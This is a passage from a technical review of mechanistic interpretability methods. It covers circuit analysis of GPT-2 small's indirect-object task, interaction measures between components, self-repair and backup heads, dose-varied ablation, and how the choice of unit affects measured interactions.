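| Duplicate token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Detect the same repetition with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
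| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Affect the output after a researcher disables the name movers |

The model finds the name that occurs twice, ignores it, and copies the other one. The role of the negative name movers is less clear, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model less confident, which would reduce the penalty for a wrong answer in training.

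If this account is right, the model should struggle when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. A similar sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit, but the account still predicted the model's behaviour on new prompts, which a patching score alone does not do.

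### Three patterns in the scores of single heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored every head using the comparison prompts with new names and no repetition. Five heads illustrate the main patterns. The ranks run from 1, for the head that most increases the right name's lead, to 144, for the one that most reduces it.

| Head | Group | PIE (rank) | INT | TIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
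| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | +1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 (143) | +0.021 | −0.828 (143) |

L9H9 can produce much of the right name's lead by itself, but removing L9H9 reduces that lead only a little. The other two name movers and most of the backup heads also have a negative INT.

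L5H5 has almost no effect by itself, yet removing it lowers the behaviour measure by more than a point. The previous token, duplicate token and other induction heads show the same pattern, and the S-inhibition heads show it more loosely. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain this by the lack of a repeated name in the comparison prompts, which means that heads that process repetition have none to process. The behaviour measure probably contributes as well, because it compares the logits of "Mary" and "John", and a comparison prompt about three other people normally contains neither name. Shifting the name movers' attention from one of those people to another should barely affect the measure. L9H9's output, by contrast, carries the name "Mary", so it raises the measure even on a prompt about other people.

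The negative name movers reduce the correct name's lead in both experiments, though L10H7 reduces it less when the rest of the network processes the target prompt.

A researcher who did not know the circuit and kept the 26 heads ranked highest by TIE would find 19 of the circuit's heads, missing the name mover L9H6, four backup heads and both negative name movers. With PIE, the researcher would find only 14, missing both previous token heads, all three duplicate token heads, three of the four induction heads, L8H6, one backup head and both negative name movers.

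The two lists together contain 23 of the 26. The other three are the negative name movers and the backup head L11H2. They reduce the right name's lead, so they come near the bottom of both rankings. Ranking by absolute size would help, since L10H7 has the largest absolute TIE of all 144 heads.

### Removing the whole circuit

On the same prompt pairs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues also removed large groups of heads by giving them their comparison values:

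| Heads removed | Fall in the right name's lead |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Removing the circuit reduces performance more than removing every head in the model, including those in the circuit. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts don't explain it. Treated as two large components, the circuit and the other heads have an xINT of −2.52, which equals 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 apart from rounding.

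The 118 other heads help while the circuit is intact, since removing them lowers the right name's lead by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, and removing them raises the lead by 1.08. A researcher who divided 4.75 by 3.68 would report that the circuit accounts for 129% of the heads' joint effect. For a hazardous behaviour, the equivalent mistake would be to assume that heads outside the circuit are irrelevant, when they may determine what the model does after a developer disables the circuit.

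### What faithfulness leaves out

Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the behaviour after they remove everything outside it. The 1.44 in the table measures this, where 0 is perfect. Wang and colleagues found a gap of only 0.46, so their circuit kept 87% of the lead of 3.56. The two results presumably differ because the teams removed heads in different ways. Wang and colleagues inserted averages, and their circuit includes each head only at certain positions in the sentence. Vaidvanathan and colleagues inserted values from individual prompts at every position.

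Since faithfulness is the effect of removing a group, the theorem applies to it. A small gap may mean that the removed components do little, or that their effects and cross-interactions cancel. Faithfulness can also miss redundancy. If a model has two identical routes and either is enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful, but disabling that route will not stop the behaviour. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without any of the backup or negative name movers, and its gap was only 0.1, a better faithfulness score than the full circuit's.

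They therefore added a test of completeness. The researcher removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares what remains. In the example with two routes, removing the first from both disables the circuit but not the model, which shows that the circuit is missing a route. To pass, a circuit must match the model for every possible set of its heads, but there are far too many sets to check. The full circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole functional groups. But a greedy search, which built up a set one head at a time, found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not explain what the circuit was missing.

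A faithfulness score also depends on which connections the researcher keeps. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even if the search selected only a few of them. In the token-copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted, keeping every outgoing connection raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones. An auditor should check which method a paper used.

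### Backup heads and the sign of INT

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they disabled all three name movers and the correct name's lead fell by only 5%. They looked for heads that now had a large direct effect on the output and kept eight, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight, L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10, resemble the name movers in what they attend to and copy.

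All four have a negative INT, which seems to confirm that they duplicate the name movers. If so, removing one of them should cost more after the name movers have gone, and its xINT with the name movers should be positive. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured this, with the three name movers as one group:

| Head | Resembles a name mover | INT | TIE | xINT with the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
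| L10H10 | Yes | −0.368 | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | Yes | −0.146 | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | Yes | −0.100 | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| L10H6 | Yes | −0.132 | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | No | −0.074 | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| L11H2 | No | +0.002 | −0.359 | +0.596 |

Three of the four heads that resemble name movers have almost the same effect with or without the name movers. The largest change is in L11H2, whose INT is almost zero. It normally lowers the right name's lead by 0.36, but raises it by 0.24 when the name movers are removed. A researcher who used a negative INT to look for backups would have started with L10H10, which shows no sign of being a backup in this test, and ignored L11H2.

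A negative INT therefore shows only that a head's effect is smaller when its whole bypass has target values, which doesn't prove that the head is redundant with any particular group. L10H10 may overlap with heads other than the name movers, or the cause may be the model's last normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes the logits. The way Wang and colleagues chose the heads may also matter, because they selected those with a large effect after the removal, and a head's effect can be large then without having grown.

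The sign of xINT is also easy to misread. Each of the four S-inhibition heads has a negative xINT with each of the nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads, as one would expect in a chain. The strongest is −0.503, for L8H6 and L5H5. The S-inhibition heads also influence the negative name movers, but all eight of those pairs have a positive xINT. For example, L10H7 lowers the right name's lead by 1.25 when L8H6 is present and by only 0.62 when it is absent. Removing L8H6 roughly halves this effect, but xINT is +0.63 because the effect is negative. Reporting a head's TIE before and after the other head is removed is safer than reporting xINT alone.

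### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between noising and denoising with two logic gates. Two components form an AND gate if a later component needs both of them, and an OR gate if either one is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, the ADDER gate, in which the components' separate contributions add up.

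The toy model has two attention heads and one later unit. Let *x* be the sum of the two heads' outputs. Each head outputs 1 when active and 0 when removed, except in the ADDER gate, where one head outputs 1.5 when active.

| Gate | Output of the later unit | Effect of removing one head | Effect of adding one head | Effect of removing both | INT | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | *x* − 1, but never below 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
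| OR | *x*, but never above 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| ADDER | *x* | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Noising finds both heads of an AND gate and neither head of an OR gate, while denoising does the opposite. Both methods find the heads of an ADDER gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) says the methods differ because every component is active at the start of noising and inactive at the start of denoising.

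Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example of an AND gate. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that responds to the two words together. Noising shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising on unrelated words finds only the neuron, because "Nobel" without "Peace" has no effect.

Most automated searches for circuits use noising, so they are weakest on OR gates. Some searches remove one connection at a time and restore it only if the behaviour changes. In an OR gate, removing the first connection has no effect, so it stays out. The second then becomes essential, so the search keeps it. The order of the search determines which of the two ends up in the circuit, and this may be one reason repeated searches give different circuits. Faster methods that estimate each effect from gradients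 leave all the other connections in place, so they may miss both.

A circuit that perfectly reproduces a hazardous behaviour can be the wrong set of components to disable, because the best circuit for reproducing a behaviour differs from the best circuit for stopping it. According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest circuit that fully reproduces a behaviour contains every connection of each AND and ADDER gate, but only one connection of each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal does the most damage contains every connection of each OR and ADDER gate, but only one of each AND gate.

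Chen and colleagues propose searching by both noising and denoising. They classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do. In GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task, OR gates mostly joined heads from the same functional group, while AND gates joined heads from different groups. For example, one name mover needed both S-inhibition and induction heads. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output. Removing circuits found by the combined search damaged performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined search recovers some of the redundancy that noising misses.

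However, the labels depend on the threshold each search uses to count a connection as important. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER gates will look like AND gates. Chen and colleagues address this by keeping the same number of connections from each search, which gave acceptable results in their tests but has no other justification.

Some real components also fit none of the three gates. In all three, an active component can only help or do nothing, but the target value of the name mover L9H6 helps the right name under denoising and hurts it under noising. Even when a gate fits, its name does not indicate the size of the interaction, since a partial backup and a complete one may both be labelled OR. A researcher who uses these labels should therefore also report the scores from the four runs.

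## When removing a component changes what the others do

Suppose an attention head raises the score of a harmful answer by 10 points, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by lowering the score by 7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 3 points. That figure correctly predicts the effect of disabling the head, but a researcher who takes it as the head's own contribution will underestimate the head and may leave it out of the circuit.

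Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use a similar example. They call the offsetting change self-repair and define it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

A component's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit if later layers do not respond to it. This differs from the pure direct effect (PDE), which measures what the component's bypass does. In the example, self-repair is −3 − (−10) = 7 points.

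### The hydra effect

Wang and colleagues had seen backup heads gain influence after they disabled the name movers in GPT-2 small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same thing in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their prompts asked for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far that logit fell.

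They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer should also disrupt any later layers that use its output. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In their examples, removing the attention output of layer 18 increased the direct effect of the attention in layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off. Several late MLP blocks, which had been lowering the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less after the removal.

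DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain why the remaining components compensate when one is removed.

### Imperfect and noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in the later layers of models of several families and sizes, but it was imperfect, so removing a head usually still lowered the logit of the correct next token. The amount of repair also varied greatly from token to token for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

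Part of it comes from the model's last normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a factor *S* proportional to its length. A head with a large direct effect tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing the head usually shortens the stream and reduces the factor to *S'*. Everything that remains then counts for more:

change in the logit = (*S*/*S'* − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S'*) × change in direct effect

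Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and *S*/*S'* is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no later head or neuron changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

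Another part of the compensation comes from a small number of neurons that behave like the one in the opening example. The last MLP block of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. In over 40% of the cases examined, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. These neurons differ between prompts. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

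Rushing and Nanda also speculate that repair might occur because each layer improves on the model's current guess at the next token. If a head that normally does some task is missing, the signal that triggers the task is still in the residual stream, and a later head may respond to it. Such a backup becomes active because something is missing, whereas the neuron in the opening example was active all along. A single ablation cannot distinguish the two cases, because the later component contributes more after the removal in both.

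### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, try to distinguish two explanations of self-repair by varying how much of a component's signal they remove. If another component switches on only after a loss, its response should stay flat until the loss is large enough, whereas if it was responding all along, its response should change steadily. They argue that the steady response alone explains self-repair.

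In their main experiments, a language model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false counterpart that differs only in the fact it asserts. They measure behaviour by the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer's spellings ("true", "True" and so on) minus the average logit of the wrong answer's spellings.

The component whose signal they alter is the core. If they give it the value *v*, the dose is

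λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

where *m* is halfway between the core's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the statement under test. At λ = +1 the core is intact. At 0 it has the halfway value, which carries no information about whether the statement is true. At −1 it has the partner's value, so its signal is reversed.

For example, take a neuron whose value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner:

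| Inserted value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation makes this neuron indicate "false" more strongly than the false statement does, rather than removing its signal. Noising always gives a dose of −1. Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average when the dataset contains both classes equally, but the dose for individual pairs can be far from 0 because the formula divides by the difference between the two statements. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of the name mover L9H6 gave a dose outside −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs. Some of the variation researchers see in self-repair may therefore be variation in the dose. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found that variation.

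### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues measure the contribution *E* of a later component *r* with the core at a given dose. They run the tested statement and its partner at that dose, save *r*'s value from the partner's run, and insert it into the run of the tested statement. *E* is the resulting fall in the verdict margin. A positive *E* means that *r* supports the correct verdict, and a negative *E* means that *r* works against it.

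They find that *E* follows an approximately straight line:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

At λ = 0, the core has the same value on both statements, so *r* can contribute only information it received by other routes. The "own" term is this contribution, and the slope γ is the amount the core's signal adds through *r* at full strength.

If γ is negative, the core's signal lowers the margin through *r* by the size of γ in the intact model. Removing the signal ends that reduction, so *r*'s contribution rises by the same amount. This looks like compensation, although *r* has not taken on a new function. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on and contributes less when the signal weakens.

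One late neuron in Mistral 7B raises the logits of words such as "false". Its effect on the margin follows the line *E* = −0.39 − 0.40λ, so it lowers the margin by about 0.8 when the core is intact (λ = 1), by about 0.4 when the core's signal is removed (λ = 0), and by almost nothing when the signal is reversed (λ = −1).

A counterweight opposes the core's signal but does not always oppose the verdict. Another Mistral neuron has an "own" of 0.25 and a γ of −0.05, so it supports the correct verdict in the intact model and supports it slightly more once the core's signal is gone.

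### Evidence from four models

Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models, each on 478 to 598 pairs of statements that it had judged correctly. In every model they found one or two neurons that clearly supported the verdict on both true and false statements, and used these as the core. They then used the weights to select later neurons and directions to test, choosing those that most strongly raise or lower the logits of words about truth or falsity.

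| Model | Neurons in the core | Fall in total effect when the core is reversed | Directions with a reliable slope | Counterweights, relays | Held-out fit (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 52.7% | 18 of 20 | 18, 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 53.9% | 17 of 22 | 14, 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | 54.9% | 14 of 16 | 9, 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 56.6% | 19 of 23 | 11, 8 | 0.65 |

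In total, 68 of the 81 directions had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights.

From the third column, Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the core carries more than half of the verdict. This is easy to misread, because they reversed the core on both statements. If the true statement is the target prompt, reversing the core on it narrows the gap between the two verdicts by TIE, and reversing it on the false statement narrows the gap by PIE. The percentages are therefore (PIE + TIE)/TE, and a core that fully controlled the verdict would score 200%. Half of each figure, 26–28%, is the core's Shapley value as a share of the total effect. That is a lot for one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands, but each model still favoured the correct verdict on average with its core reversed.

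To test the law, they fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. An *R*² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing each direction's average. The fits in the table depend on giving true and false statements separate values of "own". With a single value, the *R*² for Mistral drops to −0.41.

They also tested the law on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, with the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they examined followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name mover L10H7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, seven times the next largest. According to Ahmad and colleagues, McDougall and colleagues had already found that this head suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the name movers are weaker.

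Among the backup heads in this test, L11H2 and L10H2 had the steepest slopes, while L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 barely responded. L11H2 and L10H2 also stood out in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results on cross-interactions with the name movers. The agreement is encouraging because the two teams used different prompts and measurements.

### How much the law explains

The evidence supports a smooth, steady response more firmly than it supports a straight line. A direction counted toward the 68 if its slope was reliably different from zero, whether or not its response was straight. The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would do reasonably well. A quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the responses at those doses better than the line did, although it hardly changed the slopes.

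The formula holds only between −1 and +1, the range of values that the core naturally takes on a pair of statements. Beyond −1 most responses level off, and only 10 of the 68 directions stay on their line. This matters because the most striking results, in which a component that opposed the verdict comes to support it, often occur beyond −1. Ahmad and colleagues compare predicted and observed changes of sign for 53 directions, and the line predicts a change beyond −1 for 32 of them.

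The choice of directions limits what we can conclude from the proportion of counterweights. Qwen alone had 6,310 directions associated with words about truth or falsity, and the experiment covered 22 of them, including some that the core cannot reach. From the start, the experiment excluded components with no readable vocabulary. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of 52 to 16 is specific to their selection.

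The repair was also small, with backups restoring only 6–11% of the margin that the intervention had erased in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two results are compatible because removing a component's output shortens the residual stream vector, while replacing it with another natural value need not.

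Both tasks measure only a single word of output. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that counterweights could explain why refusals partly recover after a researcher removes the direction that produces them, but did not test this. They also accept that some components may be inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation. The law is therefore good evidence that some apparent repair, though perhaps not all, is the release of existing opposition.

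### A slope is an interaction

The slope measures how much *r*'s contribution depends on the state of the core, which makes it a form of cross-interaction. The change in *r*'s contribution when the core moves from intact to dose λ is

*E*(λ) − *E*(1) = [*Y*(core altered) − *Y*(core altered, *r* swapped)] − [*Y*(intact) − *Y*(*r* swapped)]

These are the four runs in the formula for xINT, with the core and *r* as the pair. The only difference is that Ahmad and colleagues take *r*'s inserted value from the altered model when the core is altered, so the two results can differ in size. According to the law, the change equals γ(λ − 1). When the core's signal is removed (λ = 0), this is −γ, which is positive for a counterweight and negative for a relay, the same sign as for two components in a chain.

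In the opening example, suppose the head contributes 10 points on the target prompt and nothing on the comparison prompt. The neuron's γ is −7 and its xINT with the head is +7, but the head's own INT is zero. Noising the head lowers the score from 3 to 0, and denoising it raises the score from 0 to 3, because both experiments count the neuron's response as part of the head's effect. A researcher can therefore get the same effect size from noising and denoising and still miss a later component that cancels most of the head's contribution.

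### Measuring the other components again

To find such components, a researcher can vary the dose and repeat the measurements in the altered model:

1. Record the component's value on both prompts of each pair, and work out the dose that any planned ablation would give. Exclude or report separately the pairs for which it falls outside the range from −1 to +1.
2. Set the component to several doses, such as +1, +½, 0, −½ and −1, and record the behaviour at each. If several components carry the same signal, change them together. In the models with two core neurons, altering both moved the counterweights more than altering either alone.
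3. At each dose, run the partner prompt in the same altered model and save the values of the later components. Insert them one at a time into the run of the original prompt, and record how much the behaviour changes.
4. Plot each component's contribution against the dose. A steady slope from +1 downwards indicates a response that was present all along. If the contribution stays flat and then rises, the component may be a backup that switches on after a loss.
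5. If the response is curved, check whether the component receives the signal through another one. The negative name mover L11H10 had a curved response until Ahmad and colleagues changed L10H7 together with the core, after which its response was nearly straight.

For a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, only the 24 heads in the last two layers need new measurements. With five doses and both prompts, that takes 250 runs per pair. In larger models, the weights can help narrow the search. The more closely a component's input weights matched the direction of the core's output, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The researcher cannot tell from this match whether the slope is positive or negative, so she still has to run the experiment. If she removes outputs instead of replacing them, Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation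 factor at its original value, so that she does not mistake rescaling for a response from other components.

The sign of a component's contribution at the final dose determines what a developer should do about it. If the contribution has become positive, the component now supports the behaviour, and disabling it as well should weaken the behaviour further. If the contribution has risen but is still negative, as with the Mistral neuron at a dose of 0, the component still works against the behaviour, and a developer who mistook it for a backup and disabled it would strengthen the behaviour.

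## Choosing the unit and estimating many interactions

Altering one head and remeasuring every later component takes a few hundred runs per prompt pair. Doing the same for every combination of heads is impossible. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and 2^144 (about 2 × 10^43) sets in all. Testing every pair on 1,000 prompts would take about 10 million runs, which is feasible for such a small model. For larger groups, researchers have to estimate the interactions.

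### The cost of a full search

The number of combinations depends heavily on the unit. These are the figures for GPT-2 small:

| Unit | Number of units | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 12 | 66 |
| Attention head | 144 | 10,296 |
| Feature of one SAE with 16,384 features | 16,384 | 134 million |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | 679 million |
| Direction | Infinite | Infinite |

The problem would remain hard even on a faster computer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studies the similar task of finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a network's output, whatever the other inputs are. This is easy for a perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold, because a program can rank the inputs and check whether the top few are enough. For networks with several layers, the task belongs to a class that computer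 scientists believe is harder than the NP-complete problems. These results concern the worst case, and inputs rather than components, so they are only an analogy, but they suggest why ranking works well when effects add up and can fail when they do not.

Researchers therefore take shortcuts. Mueller and colleagues mention greedy searches and selecting the components with the highest individual scores, but they don't consider either a full solution to assigning credit to groups. Gradient-based methods are much faster because they estimate each component's individual effect in a fixed total number of passes through the model. Their estimates are not always accurate.

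### Merging and splitting components

A researcher can also reduce the number of combinations by choosing larger units. Suppose she treats components A and B as one unit, G. Then:

TIE(G) = TIE(A) + TIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

The interaction between A and B is now part of G's own score. As a single unit, for example, MLP1 and MLP2 in the year-completion task have an effect of 1.107 and no interaction to report. With a third component C, the remaining interaction is

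xINT(G, C) = xINT(A, C) + xINT(B, C) + xINT(A, B, C)

so terms with opposite signs can cancel. In the extreme case, the unit is the whole residual stream, which has no bypass and therefore no INT.

Splitting a unit exposes the interactions among its parts, and which ones appear depends on how she splits it. Suppose a head adds (3, 1) to two numbers in the residual stream that were both 0, and a later layer multiplies them. The behaviour measure rises from 0 to 3. Here are two ways to split the head's output into parts that sum to (3, 1):

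| Parts | First part alone | Second part alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| (2, 2) and (1, −1) | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Under the first split, the behaviour requires both parts, while under the second, their effects add up. The network is the same in both cases, so whether two parts interact depends partly on the choice of units.

A unit can also be too small for the concept it should represent. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so testing single directions would split the concept into parts that make sense only together.

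### One function in several heads

Attention heads are a convenient unit because the architecture defines them, but a model's functions need not follow those boundaries. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides a network's weights, rather than its activity, into pieces. Each piece reads one direction from the incoming activity and writes one direction to the output. The pieces and a small remainder sum to the original weights. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. Since one weight matrix serves all the heads in a layer, a piece can span several heads.

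In the model Bushnaq and colleagues studied, one head in the second layer places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others in the layer also attend to it substantially. A researcher who tested heads would find this behaviour spread over most of the layer. Each head sets its attention by multiplying a query from the current token by a key from each earlier token. The researchers found one query piece whose removal sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. They attribute the behaviour to this query piece together with one key piece.

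The smaller unit makes the function more compact but does not remove the interaction. The two pieces contribute to attention through a product, so their joint contribution disappears if either is missing. The heads also may not be redundant copies, since there is weak evidence that they read mostly different information from the previous token.

Activity alone is a poor basis for an alarm. For example, another query piece is highly active on verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes before the verb, because a matching key piece is then active too. An alarm based on the query piece alone would also go off for "she is".

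Pieces count as irrelevant on a given input only if they can be removed in any combination. This requirement is stricter than removing them all at once, because two pieces that push the output in opposite directions can cancel out. The decomposition met it only partly. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging combination of supposedly irrelevant pieces. After 20 steps, the model's predictions had changed moderately, but after 160 they bore little relation to the original ones. Some of these pieces therefore matter in combinations that random tests are unlikely to include.

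### The additivity residual

It would be useful to know how far single effects can predict joint ones before choosing a unit. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure this for SAE features with the SAE additivity residual. It is the share of the variation in behaviour that single-feature effects leave unexplained:

residual = (mean squared error of the best additive prediction) / (variance of the behaviour across subsets)

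An additive prediction is a constant plus a fixed amount for each feature that is present. Suppose the score is 0 when neither of two features is present, 1 with either one alone and 6 with both. The best additive predictions are −1, 2, 2 and 5. Each is wrong by 1, so the mean squared error is 1. The variance of the scores is 5.5, so the residual is 1/5.5, or 18% of the variance.

The residual is also 18% for scores of 0, 5, 5 and 6, so it does not show whether features need each other or can replace each other. Because it squares the errors, it can also make a large interaction look small. In both examples, the magnitude of INT is two thirds of the total effect. Even if the behaviour depends entirely on having both features, with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 6, the residual is only 33%. For two equally strong features, a residual of 5% corresponds to an INT of about a third of the total effect.

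For each prompt, Ma and colleagues selected the 16 most active features at one layer and one token position. They sampled 384 of the 2^16 = 65,536 possible subsets by independently keeping or removing each feature with equal probability. They left the rest of the layer's activity unchanged. They fitted the additive model to 256 subsets and tested it on the other 128. They also fitted a pairwise model, which adds a term for each of the 120 pairs.

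The typical residual was positive in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task that they examined, but often small. In the main comparison, of six tasks in versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the medians ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%. Residuals were usually larger at earlier layers. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the residual for copying a name was 30% at layer 4 and 1% at layer 10. Part of the reason is that features at a later layer have fewer layers ahead of them that can combine them nonlinearly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in Llama the residual for the same task rose with depth, from 20% to 26%.

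To test whether SAE features are a good unit, Ma and colleagues compared them with random rotations of the same 16 contributions. A rotation mixes the contributions into 16 new ones with the same sum, much like the second split of (3, 1) above. The SAE features had a lower residual in all 18 comparisons. The difference was large for verb agreement in Mistral (2.2% for SAE features, 12.0% for the rotations), but in two comparisons the two were nearly tied. SAE features are therefore more additive than arbitrary directions, though a deliberate search might find directions that are more additive still.

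### How much pairs improve the predictions

Ma and colleagues measured rank fidelity, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of unseen subsets. It averaged 0.978 for the additive model and 0.996 for the pairwise model, and the pairwise model scored higher in all 18 combinations of model and task. Replacing the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen groups of three gave worse predictions, so the improvement did not come merely from having more terms.

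A model with a rank fidelity of 0.978 can still wrongly predict whether removing a set of features will strengthen or weaken the behaviour, which a developer needs to know. The additive model got this wrong for 5–13% of unseen subsets, depending on the model and task, and the pairwise model did so for 2–11%.

Single effects were much less reliable in a steering test, in which the researchers added features to Llama's activity instead of removing them. They tested 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations of 16 published features, each from a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions.

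| Model | Unexplained variation | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 64% | 0.587 |
| Pairwise | 39% | 0.779 |

The pairwise model was better overall, but its rank fidelity was lower than the additive model's in 4 of the 14 subject areas, including law (0.42 compared with 0.51). Several differences from the main experiment could explain why the effects were so far from additive, but the experiment does not separate them. The researchers added features at different layers, so a feature added at one layer changed the input to later ones. Accuracy also counts each answer as either right or wrong, and such a threshold can create interactions.

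The main experiment is probably the more favourable case because it tested features at the same layer and position. Such features cannot feed into each other, so the experiment excluded chains of components like those in the name-completion circuit. Tests of heads or features across many layers will probably give results closer to those of the steering test.

### One pair in different backgrounds

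The pairwise terms resemble xINT, but they are not the same quantity. The Möbius transform explains how they are related. Start with every component at its comparison value, and let *v*(S) be the change in behaviour when the components in set S move to their target values. The transform gives each set the part of its effect that its smaller subsets do not explain:

*m*(S) = *v*(S) − (the sum of *m* over every smaller subset of S)

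For a single component, *m* is just its effect. For a pair, *m*(A, B) = *v*(A, B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B).

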